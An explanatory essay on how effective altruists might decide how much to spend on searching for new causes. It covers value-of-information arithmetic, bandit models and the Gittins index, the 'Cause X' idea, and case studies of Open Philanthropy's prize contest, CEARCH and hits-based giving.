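# Explore–exploit reasoning in how effective altruists choose causes

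## When is it worth looking for a better cause?

Effective altruism is a research field and social movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or work, and to put them into practice. Effective altruists call a broad problem to work on, such as malaria or factory farming, a cause. Cause prioritization means comparing causes to decide which should get money and people. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, roughly 1,850 respondents rated risks from advanced AI and global health and poverty highest, followed by biosecurity (chiefly preventing pandemics) and animal welfare. Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its importance (how many individuals the problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money and attention others give it) and tractability (how much progress extra money could bring).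 *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), uses lead poisoning as an example. Lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem, about a hundredth of what went to malaria or tuberculosis. Lead poisoning is also tractable. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels fell by about 30%.

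The test ranks causes that somebody has already investigated, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on looking for better ones. Exploration means spending resources to learn which opportunities exist and how good they are, and exploitation means putting resources into the best opportunity known so far. *Explore-exploit tradeoff*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes this as a choice between seeking new information and acting on existing information. A donor can spend each dollar on only one of these, so they need a way to compare the value of further research with the value of a grant to the best known opportunity.

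Decision theorists make that comparison with the value of information, which is how much better one expects to do by learning something before deciding than by deciding now. "Expects" here refers to expected value, the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the EA Forum's *Value of information*, the value of a piece of information depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. A study that changes no grants has no value in this sense, even if it is fascinating.

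### An invented example

Suppose a fund has $100 million to give away. It knows of one good cause, which yields 10 units of good per $1 million. Another cause, which nobody has examined, has a 10% chance of yielding 50 units per $1 million and a 90% chance of yielding nothing.

Without research, the fund should back the known cause, which gives it 1,000 units. The unexamined cause has an expected yield of 0.1 × 50 = 5 units per $1 million, half the known cause's yield.

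Now suppose a $5 million study would show for certain whether the new cause is good. The fund would have $95 million left to give. There is a 90% chance that the study shows the new cause to be a dud, in which case the fund gives the $95 million to the known cause and achieves 950 units. There is a 10% chance that the new cause turns out to be good, in which case the same money achieves 4,750. The expected total is 0.9 × 950 + 0.1 × 4,750 = 1,330 units. This is a third more than the 1,000 units the fund could expect without the study, even though the fund will most likely end up achieving 50 units less.

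Real studies are imperfect. If this one misses a good cause half the time, the chance of a discovery falls to 5%, and the expected total falls to 0.95 × 950 + 0.05 × 4,750 = 1,140, which is still more than 1,000.

Whether the research is worthwhile depends on the size of the budget. After a perfect study, each remaining $1 million yields 14 units on average (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50), compared with 10 without the study. A fund with a budget of B million dollars breaks even when 14 × (B − 5) = 10 × B, or B = 17.5. Below $17.5 million, the fund should skip the research and give to the known cause. With the study that misses half the time, the average falls to 12 units and the threshold rises to $30 million.

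People often run exploration together with taking risky bets and with spreading money across causes. The same fund could do either, and the results are quite different:

| What the fund does with its $100 million | Expected units |
|---|---|
| Gives everything to the known cause | 1,000 |
| Bets everything on the unexamined cause | 500 |
| Splits the money evenly between the two | 750 |
| Pays for a perfect study, then chooses | 1,330 |
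| Pays for a study that misses half the time, then chooses | 1,140 |

The bet and the split do badly with these numbers but would do better with others. If the unexamined cause had a 30% chance of being good, its expected yield would be 15 units per $1 million, and a fund that couldn't do research should back it immediately. A fund that pays for a study gains because it can choose a cause after learning something, which the bet and the split don't allow.

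### What makes a search worth its cost

In the example, the fund is free to move all $100 million. Suppose instead that it has already promised $85 million to groups working on the known cause. Only $15 million can move, the study costs a third of that, and the expected total drops to 990 units, less than the fund would have achieved without the study. Even a rich foundation may have little money free to move if it has made firm commitments. The new cause must also be able to use the money well. Causes usually have diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar does less good than the one before. Even with all $100 million free to move, the study would just break even if the new cause could use only its first $12.5 million at the high rate and the rest had to go to the known cause.

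The philosopher Amanda Askell makes a similar calculation in *The Moral Value of Information* (2017). She imagines a doctor who cannot tell two equally common diseases apart. Drug A adds ten years of life to a patient with one disease and nothing to a patient with the other. Drug B does the reverse, so each adds five years on average. Drug C is new and works equally well on both diseases, but the only evidence is a single trial, so it may add two years or ten, with even odds, for an average of six. Each drug costs $100, so a doctor who goes by the averages prescribes C.

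A $5,000 trial would reveal which kind of drug C is. If it adds only two years, the doctor goes back to A or B and every later patient gains three years. The chance of that is one half, so the trial gains an expected 1.5 years per later patient. The same $5,000 would have bought drug C for fifty patients, or 300 expected years, so the trial makes up for those lost years after about 200 patients. (Askell puts the threshold at 2,000, but it is 200 on the example's figures.) The trial is clearly worthwhile for a large hospital, but not for a doctor with a dozen patients.

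A donor's willingness to move money is of little use if causes are all about equally good. If the good case in the invented example is worth 15 units instead of 50, even a perfect study leaves the fund slightly worse off, at 997.5 units. The case for searching therefore depends heavily on how much causes differ, and effective altruists generally believe they differ greatly. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarizes an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano that some causes do orders of magnitude more good than others. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, says some charities are 100 or even 1,000 times as effective as others. A donor can't assume that causes differ by as much, though. Much of the gap between charities may also lie within a single cause, where a donor could do more good by switching charities without looking for a new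 cause.

For such a spread, *How Important is Exploration and Prioritization?* (written in 2022, published in 2025) argues that more than half of all effort should go to looking for new projects. The argument assumes that the value of projects follows a power law, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. The recommendation for comparing projects already identified is similar. Given nine equally promising and unrelated projects aimed at the far future, one should put as much effort into evaluating each as into working on the eventual winner, which leaves a tenth of the effort for the work itself.

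The author gives the claim about searching only a 45% chance of being true, and a 20% chance of being true for roughly the reasons given in the model. This caution is warranted because the model mostly ignores diminishing returns, leaves out projects that do harm, and concentrates on the power law when a milder distribution is also possible, which the author says exaggerates the importance of exploring. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the figure of one half.

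A wide spread also doesn't help if research cannot tell good causes from bad. The study that misses half the good causes was still worth buying, and the fund would break even if it missed almost seven in eight. False alarms do more damage. Suppose the study spots every good cause but also approves half the bad ones. A favourable result would then raise the chance that the new cause is good from 10% to only 18%, for an expected yield of about 9 units per $1 million. The fund would rightly stay with the known cause whatever the result, so the $5 million it spent on the study would be wasted.

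Askell uses two coins to show which beliefs research is likely to change. One coin has never been tested, and the other has been flipped a million times and come up heads about half the time. The probability of heads on the next flip is 50% for both, but five heads in a row should change one's mind about the untested coin and hardly at all about the other. Askell calls a belief that would barely shift "resilient", and concludes that when two interventions have the same expected value, donors should generally prefer to invest in the one with *less* evidence behind it, because they stand to learn more. This goes against the habit of favouring proven charities. However, in the later book chapter *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (2019), Askell notes that a sceptic may need substantial evidence before expecting any intervention to do much better than nothing. For such a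 sceptic, an untested intervention will seldom have the same expected value as a proven one. It can still be worth studying when its expected value is lower, as the unexamined cause in the example was, but only if the best case is good enough.

The value of a study also depends on how long it takes. If the fund has to pay out $20 million a year for five years, and backs the known cause while it waits, a perfect study that takes two years brings the expected total to 1,170 units. If the study takes four years, the total is 1,010, and if it takes five, the fund will have spent all its money by the time it gets the answer. Askell thinks effective altruists are well placed to benefit from exploring, since they see their project as lasting for generations and can use a discovery many times. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon should weigh this benefit differently. Askell describes two donors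 who each give $100 to a charity that works to prevent human extinction. Carla gives so that humanity will have longer to discover what the best causes are, while Bella gives mainly to find out how much good the charity does. Their donations look the same to an outsider, which makes it hard to measure how much exploring a movement does.

### Slot machines and causes

Bella learns by giving, much as a gambler learns by playing in the multi-armed bandit problem, the standard mathematical model of exploring and exploiting. The gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs, and each pull brings both a payout and information about that machine. In the invented example, if the fund learned as much from a $5 million grant to the unexamined cause as from the study, the expected total would be 1,355 units instead of 1,330, because the grant itself might do some good.

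A common rule of thumb for the gambler is to play the machine that looks best 90% of the time and pick one at random the other 10%. The rule is easy to follow, and it keeps the gambler from sticking forever with a machine that only had a lucky start. But it is crude, because the random pulls go equally to promising machines and to ones that have already proved hopeless, and the share of random pulls stays at 10% however much the gambler has learned.

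John Gittins found a much better rule for a large class of such problems. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain that it compares each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one, and they give an example with three boxes. One is already open and holds 10. The other two are closed, and opening either costs 1. Box 1 has an even chance of holding 14 or nothing. Box 2 has a one-in-five chance of holding 18, and otherwise holds nothing. The player may open as many boxes as she likes but keeps the contents of only one.

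If she could open only one more box, she should choose Box 1, which would give her an expected result of 11, compared with 10.6 for Box 2. Since she can open both, she should start with Box 2, the long shot. If it holds 18, she stops, and if it is empty, she can still try Box 1. Her expected result is 11.4 in this order and 11.3 in the reverse order.

The Gittins index gives this answer without a comparison of every possible sequence. The index of a closed box is the sure payoff G at which opening the box would only just cover its cost c. If v is the unknown content of the box, G solves

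E[max(v − G, 0)] = c,

where E stands for the expected value. For Box 2 the solution is 13, since a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 is worth exactly the cost of 1. For Box 1 it is 12. The player always takes the option with the highest index, and an open box counts at its actual content. The same reasoning applied to the invented fund shows how far exploration can depart from a ranking by expected yield. The unexamined cause has an expected yield of 5 units per $1 million, but the perfect study would be worth buying unless the known cause yielded about 33.

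Inspecting a box can also take two stages, with a brief look at the label before the greater effort of opening it. Coefficient Giving chooses causes in a similar way. Its staff begin with a quick, shallow investigation and go deeper only if the cause looks promising.

Readers of the EA Forum argued in February 2017 about whether any of this tells effective altruists how much to explore, under a post that called for more spending on exploration. One commenter suggested the bandit problem as an analogy for choosing causes, with the 90/10 rule as an approximate solution. Another replied that 10% suits options that differ little. If a cause's plausible cost-effectiveness spans more than a factor of ten, the share for exploring should probably be higher. Anyone who accepts the movement's usual claims about how widely causes differ therefore has no reason to settle on 10%. The same commenter pointed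 out that a donor with realistic probabilities for each cause could calculate Gittins indices instead.

The post's author doubted that the model fitted at all, because a gambler cannot make her pulls more efficient, whereas a movement can increase its capacity to explore by hiring researchers or founding an institute. A commenter answered that the model could cover this by letting the gambler pull several levers at once, get results sooner or read them more accurately. That seems right, but the movement must then choose how much capacity to add as well as where to use it.

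Scully and Terenin add to the doubts by describing where the Gittins index stops being optimal. It can fail when the payoffs of different options are correlated, as the payoffs of causes often are. For example, evidence about how far people can influence the distant future bears on both AI risk and biosecurity. The index can also fail when the player may take a box without opening it, as a donor may fund a cause without examining it. It still performs well in many such cases, and Scully and Terenin recommend using it to guide the design of decision rules even where nobody can prove it is optimal.

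The post's author also pointed out that nobody knows how many options there are, a difficulty that a better index would not remove. The player in the box problem can see every box and knows the odds for each. A donor can put rough odds on a known cause, but can't estimate odds or compute an index for one that nobody has thought of yet.

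## The search for "Cause X" and the programmes that paid for it

Some effective altruists have made finding such a cause a goal in itself. In *Moral Progress and Cause X*, a short talk at an effective altruism conference, the philosopher William MacAskill (2016) named it "Cause X" and suggested that discovering it may be among the movement's most important aims.

MacAskill argues from history that people in every generation have taken part in terrible wrongs that seemed normal to them. Aristotle spent his life working out how to live ethically, yet it didn't occur to him that keeping slaves might be wrong. MacAskill sees the same blindness in the subjugation of women and the persecution of gay people. If every earlier generation missed something grave, ours probably has too. People a few centuries from now will probably think us barbarians for some practice, and effective altruists could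 do a great deal of good by working out which one.

Cause X may be a problem that nobody has clearly conceived of, and that would sound laughable today, as animal welfare and the risk of human extinction would have 200 years ago. Or it may be a problem that people know about but have set aside for bad reasons. The difference matters to anyone funding a search, because researchers can look for neglected problems in health statistics and academic journals, but it is much harder to say where to look for a problem that has no name.

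### A longer version of the argument

The philosopher Evan Williams had already made a fuller case in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, and he gives two reasons to think that Western societies are in the middle of one without knowing it.

Williams's first argument is much the same as MacAskill's. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so he doubts that his generation is the one.

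The second reason comes from probability rather than history. Suppose we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent judgements, such as that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that our response to world poverty isn't one either. The chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that we are wrong about at least one. Williams thinks this estimate is conservative, partly because some errors rule each other out. For example, a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance that we are making one would rise to 75%.

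But errors can be correlated. If animals matter far more than most people think, farming, fishing and animal experiments may all be catastrophes. In the extreme case, where the 15 judgements are either all right or all wrong, the chance of any catastrophe is only 5%, though it would be much worse. Confidence in each of our practices still doesn't justify the same confidence in all of them together, but we shouldn't rely much on the 46% figure.

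Most of Williams's examples are of MacAskill's second kind, since people already argue about abortion, prisons and farm animals. His one really strange example, in a footnote, is that the two halves of the brain may not share a single consciousness, and a dominant mind in one half may give orders to a subordinate mind in the other. In that case, the United States would have 300 million unnoticed slaves.

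Williams and MacAskill recommend different remedies. MacAskill wants effective altruists to search for the missing problem. Williams wants society as a whole to make faster intellectual progress, in science as well as ethics, and to keep the savings and flexible laws that would let it change quickly. He doesn't think we can guard against each possible error separately. We may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and money spent guarding against one mistake isn't available for another. Flexibility helps whatever the mistake is. Effective altruists call the benefit of being able to change course later "option value", and a foundation can preserve it by leaving money uncommitted, even if it never pays for a search.

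### Would a search find anything?

Both arguments give good reasons to think that an unseen problem exists, but much weaker reasons to think that looking for it would work. Aristotle is an awkward example for MacAskill because he was one of the cleverest people of his time and thought about ethics all his life, yet did not see that slavery was wrong. Clever people who think about ethics today may well miss our equivalent.

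Finding a problem also doesn't make it tractable. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, concludes that something ought to be done if experiments confirm the second mind in Williams's footnote. However, it is hard to think of anything a donor could fund. Even when a solution exists, the discovery has to reach the right people. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who can design a net that doesn't harm them. The dolphins benefit only if somebody combines what these three know and persuades the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them.

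The best reply is that a search can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. In the invented example, a failed search loses the fund 50 units of good, and a successful one achieves 3,800 units more than a failed one, so the fund breaks even with about a 1.3% chance of success. Aristotle's failure may also be weak evidence about people who deliberately look for their own society's mistakes. People do sometimes find such problems, as the first people to take animal welfare seriously did.

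This is a good argument for a cheap search by a donor who would move a lot of money afterwards, but it doesn't show that the search should be one of the movement's main aims. The 1.3% threshold depends on the example's generous assumptions, and nobody knows whether the real chance of success is above it or far below it. The best available evidence is the results of searches that people have paid for.

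### The Cause Exploration Prizes

In May 2022, *Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes* (Gertler and Smith, 2022) invited essays of up to 5,000 words on new causes Open Philanthropy should consider funding, or on several narrower questions. Gertler and Smith hoped the contest would identify new causes and people who might later work for Open Philanthropy. The best entry would win $25,000, three others $15,000 each and twenty more $500 each. Up to 200 other good-faith entrants would receive $200 each, bringing the maximum total to $120,000.

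Almost any adult could enter, apart from Open Philanthropy's employees and their families. Open Philanthropy's *Rules & FAQs* didn't require authors to be experts, but did require them to submit unpublished work and engage critically with the relevant academic literature. The literature requirement is a sensible way to keep out careless entries, but it also favours problems that academics already study, so the contest suits MacAskill's second kind of Cause X better than his first.

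The contest was part of Open Philanthropy's work on global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy has a separate programme for risks such as advanced AI and pandemics, so the contest didn't cover all possible causes. But the judges didn't apply this restriction very strictly, and they gave an honourable mention to an essay on war between the United States and China.

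Smith announced the results in *Cause Exploration Prizes*, after more than 150 good-faith entries had come in. The top prize went to Ben Stewart for an essay on organophosphate pesticides and other substances that damage the nervous system. The second prizes went to essays on violence against women and girls, sickle cell disease, and shareholder activism. All of these topics were already known. The honourable mentions included some odder ideas, such as research on the genes of people who need little sleep. Smith added that Open Philanthropy hadn't checked every claim and didn't necessarily endorse the winning arguments, so it had paid for a set of leads.

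The prizes were a cheap way to find leads. They came to at least $105,000, while Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022. That is about $1 in prizes for every $6,000 in grants, not counting the staff time needed to read the essays. Finding a single good cause would have repaid the cost many times over.

There is no clear evidence that any winning idea led to a grant. The four grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Cause Exploration Prizes* (2022) are the prizes themselves. They add up to $64,000 instead of $70,000 because Scott Behmer, who wrote the essay on shareholder activism, asked for $6,000 of his prize to go to charity. Berger's review of the year mentions the contest but doesn't attribute any grants to it.

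Two later decisions come close. Berger lists a grant for campaigns in which investors press companies to keep their promises on farm animal welfare, which resembles shareholder activism, but he doesn't connect it to the prizes. Open Philanthropy announced in a newsletter a new programme on public health policy that would cover pesticide suicides, with Smith as one of three people in charge. But Stewart's essay was about the slow harm that pesticides do to the nervous system, a different problem even if some of the same bans would help with both. A foundation can also learn from an essay without crediting it, so the lack of a recorded grant doesn't prove the ideas had no influence.

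The contest did better at finding people. Stewart, who won the contest for new causes, joined Open Philanthropy in September 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ben Stewart*, and worked on its team for comparing causes among global catastrophic risks. Longview's *Ben Stewart* lists him as a grantmaker at Longview, another funder, working on AI, one of the movement's largest existing causes. Akhil Bansal, who wrote the essay on violence against women and girls, advises The Life You Can Save's *Women and Girls Fund*. In February 2026 the fund gave about $40,600 to CEDOVIP, a Ugandan group that works to prevent domestic violence. It is unclear whether the prize had anything to do with that.

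In the comments on *Cause Exploration Prizes*, Smith explained that the judges relied mainly on blind, independent reviews. Even so, nine of the ten entries with the most votes from EA Forum readers won a prize or an honourable mention. Those essays may have been the best. But if the judges and readers had similar tastes, an idea that most effective altruists would laugh at had little chance with either group. The two groups didn't agree completely, though. In a prediction tournament on the results, none of the forecasters bet on sickle cell disease or shareholder activism.

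### CEARCH's attempt at a systematic search

Essays by 150 authors are hard to compare because each author makes different assumptions. Joel Tan founded the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) in 2022 to judge many causes by a single method. Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, incubated CEARCH and gave it $100,000. At its launch, CEARCH hoped to discover a Cause X every three years, a target Tan admitted was fairly arbitrary.

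CEARCH spends one week on a first study of a cause. If the estimated cost-effectiveness is at least ten times that of a top charity recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities mainly in global health, CEARCH spends two more weeks on the cause and interviews experts. A cause that still meets the threshold gets another four weeks. CEARCH sets the threshold high because quick estimates usually turn out too optimistic. This optimism is a good reason to drop a cause that looks weak even at first, but a high threshold can also exclude a good cause that the first study underrates. The causes that pass will tend to be those with the most inflated estimates, and later rounds can correct this only if they bring in new evidence.

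The estimate itself comes from a formula for the value of putting more resources into a cause:

value = t × Σ (p × m × s × c)

For each benefit or cost, CEARCH multiplies the probability (p), the moral weight per individual (m), the number of individuals affected at any one time (s), and the persistence (c). It adds these products and multiplies the sum by t, the share of the problem that an extra unit of resources would solve.

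The first three studies gave these results. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

| Work on the cause | DALYs averted per $100,000 | Compared with a GiveWell top charity | Rank Tan expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for asteroid defence | 1,352 | 2.1 times | 3 |
| Developing vaccines for fungal infections | 1,104 | 1.7 times | 1 |
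| Lobbying for nuclear disarmament | 248 | 0.39 times | 2 |

None of the three causes came near the tenfold bar. CEARCH took their unexpected ranking as some evidence against choosing causes by intuition, but warned against reading too much into three cases. The warning is justified because the figures for asteroids and fungal infections are close enough that a modest change in the assumptions could reverse their order.

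CEARCH later listed 650 causes and had researched about 20 of them, or about 3%, when Charity Entrepreneurship profiled it in *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*. If each cause took a week, the first round alone would take one researcher more than twelve years. Tan had said at the launch that he didn't know whether a broad, systematic search was feasible, given how long even the shallow studies were taking.

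The list also leaves out animals. CEARCH's *Longlist of Causes* explains that the organization lacks good moral weights for them, and says this doesn't mean animal causes are unimportant. The omission is still a serious gap in a search for Cause X, because the historical argument is largely about people who gave too little weight to others, and animals are one of the first places to look for a similar mistake.

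CEARCH found three ideas especially cost-effective: policies to reduce salt in food, which would prevent high blood pressure; taxes on sugary drinks, which would prevent diabetes; and policies to keep people fed after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked out the sun. Again, these ideas address problems that people already knew about. At the launch, Tan had speculated that a Cause X might be a thousand or even ten thousand times as good as GiveWell's top charities. On Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, he gave a far lower figure for policy work against chronic diseases, which he thought was probably ten or more times as good in expectation, but much riskier.

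Salt and sugar policies also led to a dispute about moral weights. CEARCH had surveyed effective altruists on how much they valued freedom of choice, then lowered the result because educated people tend to be more liberal than the average person. One critic objected that this treats a strong concern for autonomy as a reason to discount it. Tan replied that he wanted the weight an average human would give, and that people generally put life and health ahead of freedom. His adjustment makes sense if the aim is to represent what people want, but it wouldn't necessarily help to find a moral blind spot. The average citizen of ancient Athens, for example, would probably have given the freedom of slaves very little weight.

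Unlike the prizes, CEARCH's research has visibly affected what others fund. Tan says his report on high blood pressure informed a new charity idea at Charity Entrepreneurship and CEARCH's own grants, which include $100,000 to a group working on salt reduction in the Philippines. Fairless (2024) proposed that charity in *Advocacy for salt intake reduction* and thanked Tan for extensive support. Charity Entrepreneurship says CEARCH also helped the donor organization Founders Pledge decide whether to make a multi-million dollar grant on salt policy, but doesn't say what Founders Pledge decided.

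CEARCH estimates that its work is more than ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Charity Entrepreneurship calls its estimate of eight times "independent", although it incubated and funded CEARCH. Its estimate is also for an organization of this type, not for what CEARCH has achieved. Charity Entrepreneurship rightly warns readers not to take either number literally.

CEARCH had raised $262,000 by the time of the profile. If its recommended causes are ten times as good as GiveWell's top charities, then by a rough calculation it would need to move only about $290,000 from those charities to its own causes to reach the larger figure, a tenfold return on the money it raised. The multiplier therefore depends mostly on the estimates for the causes and on whether donors would have funded them anyway.

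By 2025, CEARCH's main difficulty had shifted from finding ideas to moving money. In an update published by Ambitious Impact, which runs Charity Entrepreneurship, CEARCH called its work "very meta and speculative" and named the amount of money it moved as its main bottleneck. It planned to spend more time reaching out to donors, particularly in Asia. CEARCH has the same problem as the fund with too little money free to move, except that it has to persuade other people to move theirs.

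CEARCH is still active in Singapore, where it does research, makes grants and advises donors. It posted most of its studies of causes on the EA Forum between October 2022 and January 2024. A later study, *Deep Report on Effective Giving in Asia* (January 2026), recommends persuading more people in rich East Asian countries to give to effective charities. CEARCH estimates that this would do about ten times as much good as giving directly to GiveWell's charities, but calls the estimate highly uncertain. This may be a good idea, but it would mostly raise money for causes that effective altruists already support.

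CEARCH also ran a small contest, the *Cause Exploration Contest* (2023), which offered $300 for a promising cause and $700 for a new way of searching. Its examples of search methods included "consulting weird philosophy" and looking up death certificates. Death certificates can reveal a neglected disease, but finding a problem like the one in Williams's footnote would take weird philosophy. In *CEARCH's Cause Exploration Contest*, Tan and Pinsent (2023) gave the award for a cause to bean soaking. Families in sub-Saharan Africa would use less fuel if they soaked their beans before cooking them, though it isn't clear how easy it would be to persuade them.

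### Paying individuals to explore

A funder can also pay one person to study a neglected problem for a while. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, paid a salary for research on extreme pain. This research preceded ClusterFree, an initiative to help people with cluster headaches get safe and effective pain relief. Parra and algekalipso (2025) say in *Announcing ClusterFree* that the condition affects about 3 million adults each year, and they consider it one of the largest sources of preventable extreme suffering in humans.

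Doctors have long known about cluster headaches, so they would be a Cause X of the second kind, if they are one at all. The posts listed in EA Forum's *Cluster headache* show how slowly the idea developed. Two authors wrote about the headaches' frequency and treatment in August 2019. Alfredo Parra published an estimate of the global burden of pain in November 2024, and ClusterFree followed a year later. A funder who judged the research after twelve months might have seen no result. It is still too early to tell how many patients ClusterFree will help.

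Another small grant, of $50,000, went to the Far Out Initiative to work on drugs and genetic changes that would imitate the condition of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel pain. The team hoped to end the suffering of farm animals, and eventually all suffering. Putera reports in *Mo Putera's Quick takes* that the project did not succeed. Of the searches here, this came closest to the kind of idea that MacAskill expected people to laugh at. One failure at that price is weak evidence about whether such grants are worthwhile. To judge that, a funder would need to know how many similar grants people have made and what became of each.

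## Risky bets and several worldviews at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy makes long-shot grants on a much larger scale. In April 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, committed it to hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes will outweigh the failures. He was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

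The justification for risky bets is expected value. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a late 2025 restatement, keeps Karnofsky's original example. One $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 deaths. Another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the safe one.

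Karnofsky thought the long shots would often be better, because philanthropists don't answer to voters or shareholders and can fund ideas that governments and companies won't. He also pointed to past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for early work on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment wanted nothing to do with it. One success of that size makes up for many failures. These examples show that such bets can succeed, but not how often, because we remember the ones that worked.

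To leave room for hits, Karnofsky dropped several ordinary rules of careful giving. He didn't require strong evidence, since ideas with strong evidence usually have funders too. Nor did he require a good chance of success or defer to experts, although he would have worried if no expert agreed with him. He also accepted controversy, and grants that his staff couldn't fully justify in writing. Instead, he relied on people who knew a field deeply and compared a project's best and worst plausible results. This makes it easier to fund an untested cause, but harder for an outsider to tell a good bet from a bad one. The 2025 version is a little more cautious. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which it treats as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

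### When does a failed bet teach anything?

A risky bet is exploration only if the funder learns something from it that could change a later decision. If a project fails and nobody can tell whether the idea was wrong or the team was unlucky, the bet was not exploration.

Even a clear failure is weak evidence against a field when failure was likely anyway. Suppose a field has a 50% chance of being promising, and that one project in ten succeeds in a promising field and none succeed in an unpromising one. After one failed project, the chance that the field is promising falls to 47%, and after ten failures in a row it falls to 26%.

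Coefficient Giving tries to learn more from its failures than this. It funds only projects with clear goals, and its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and check the forecasts later. Over hundreds of grants, they can find out whether the projects they gave a 10% chance succeed about a tenth of the time. This teaches them mostly about their own judgement and less about which causes are good.

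Some failures are also easier to interpret than others. Coefficient Giving paid for research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a mosquito population. The research hasn't yet saved any lives, but it advanced the science, and a funder can see how far the technology has progressed. After COVID-19, Coefficient Giving supported campaigns for pandemic preparedness. Governments never authorized most of the proposed money, and it is hard to say whether better campaigns would have secured it.

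Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, admits the weakness in an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, writing that the potential gains from hits-based grants can "more than make up for the lack of learning". That may well be true, and it is a good reason to make the grants, but not a reason to count them as exploration.

### Why back several worldviews?

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy divides its money at the highest level. A worldview is a set of debatable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours one kind of giving, and worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews one finds plausible. He noted that he was writing about causes already identified, not about how to find new ones.

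He began with the case against the policy. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages on egg farms spared over 200 hens from confinement per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-life-years, at $0.01 each. The Against Malaria Foundation, then GiveWell's top charity, saved a year of human life for about $100. If the two kinds of year count equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year counts for 100 hen years, they still do 100 times as much, and if hens don't matter, they do no good. The two are about equal only if a hen year is worth close to a ten-thousandth of a human year. One is therefore probably far better than the other, and a funder might simply choose the one it thinks is better.

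Karnofsky's reply depends on diminishing returns. In causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good as each of the others, and each of the others achieves 1 unit of good with a tenth of the money. An even split then achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving everything to the best worldview achieves 2 × 5 = 10. If the best worldview is r times as good as each of the others, giving it everything achieves 2r units and an even split achieves r + 9, so giving it everything does more good only when r is above 9.

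A funder can also choose something in between. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good, the best split looks like this:

| How many times better the favourite is | Everything to the favourite | Even split | Best split | Favourite's share in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 20 | 40 | 29 | 43.4 | 89% |

Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to give every plausible worldview some money, but a poor reason to give them equal shares, which Karnofsky never claimed to want. If the favourite worldview were 100 times as good, it should get almost 99% of the money. Karnofsky accepted that the argument from diminishing returns works only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value, and he thought the plausible ones were similar after allowing for his own possible mistakes.

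Mistakes about what a worldview is worth can make a large difference. Karnofsky supposed that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even split is certain to include the 1,000-unit worldview and achieves at least 1,008 units. Backing only the apparent favourite achieves about 208 on average, because it has a one-in-ten chance of being that worldview. A funder who could identify the 1,000-unit worldview would give it all the money and achieve 2,000. Spreading money is a fairly good substitute for knowledge in this case, but knowledge would still add nearly 1,000 units.

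Karnofsky also had an argument that needs no common scale. He imagined people with incompatible values agreeing how to use money before they knew who would have any, behind a "veil of ignorance". They might agree that anyone who became very rich would also fund the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten people will get all the money. Without a deal, each has a one-in-ten chance of achieving 2 units for their own cause, or 0.2 on average, whereas a deal guarantees each of them 1 unit, though the winner gives up half of what they could have achieved.

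This agreement is hypothetical, and its terms depend on who takes part. Cause X, a problem nobody has thought of, has no one to bargain for it, so even a perfectly fair deal would give it nothing.

### What diversification does for learning

Two of Karnofsky's practical arguments do concern learning. One is option value. Open Philanthropy hired staff and built relationships in several causes so that it could expand quickly if one of them later looked much better than the rest. Karnofsky had recently changed his mind on three important questions, so another change of view was a real possibility. Keeping options open mainly prepares a funder to use new information, although staff who work in a cause for years also learn a lot about it.

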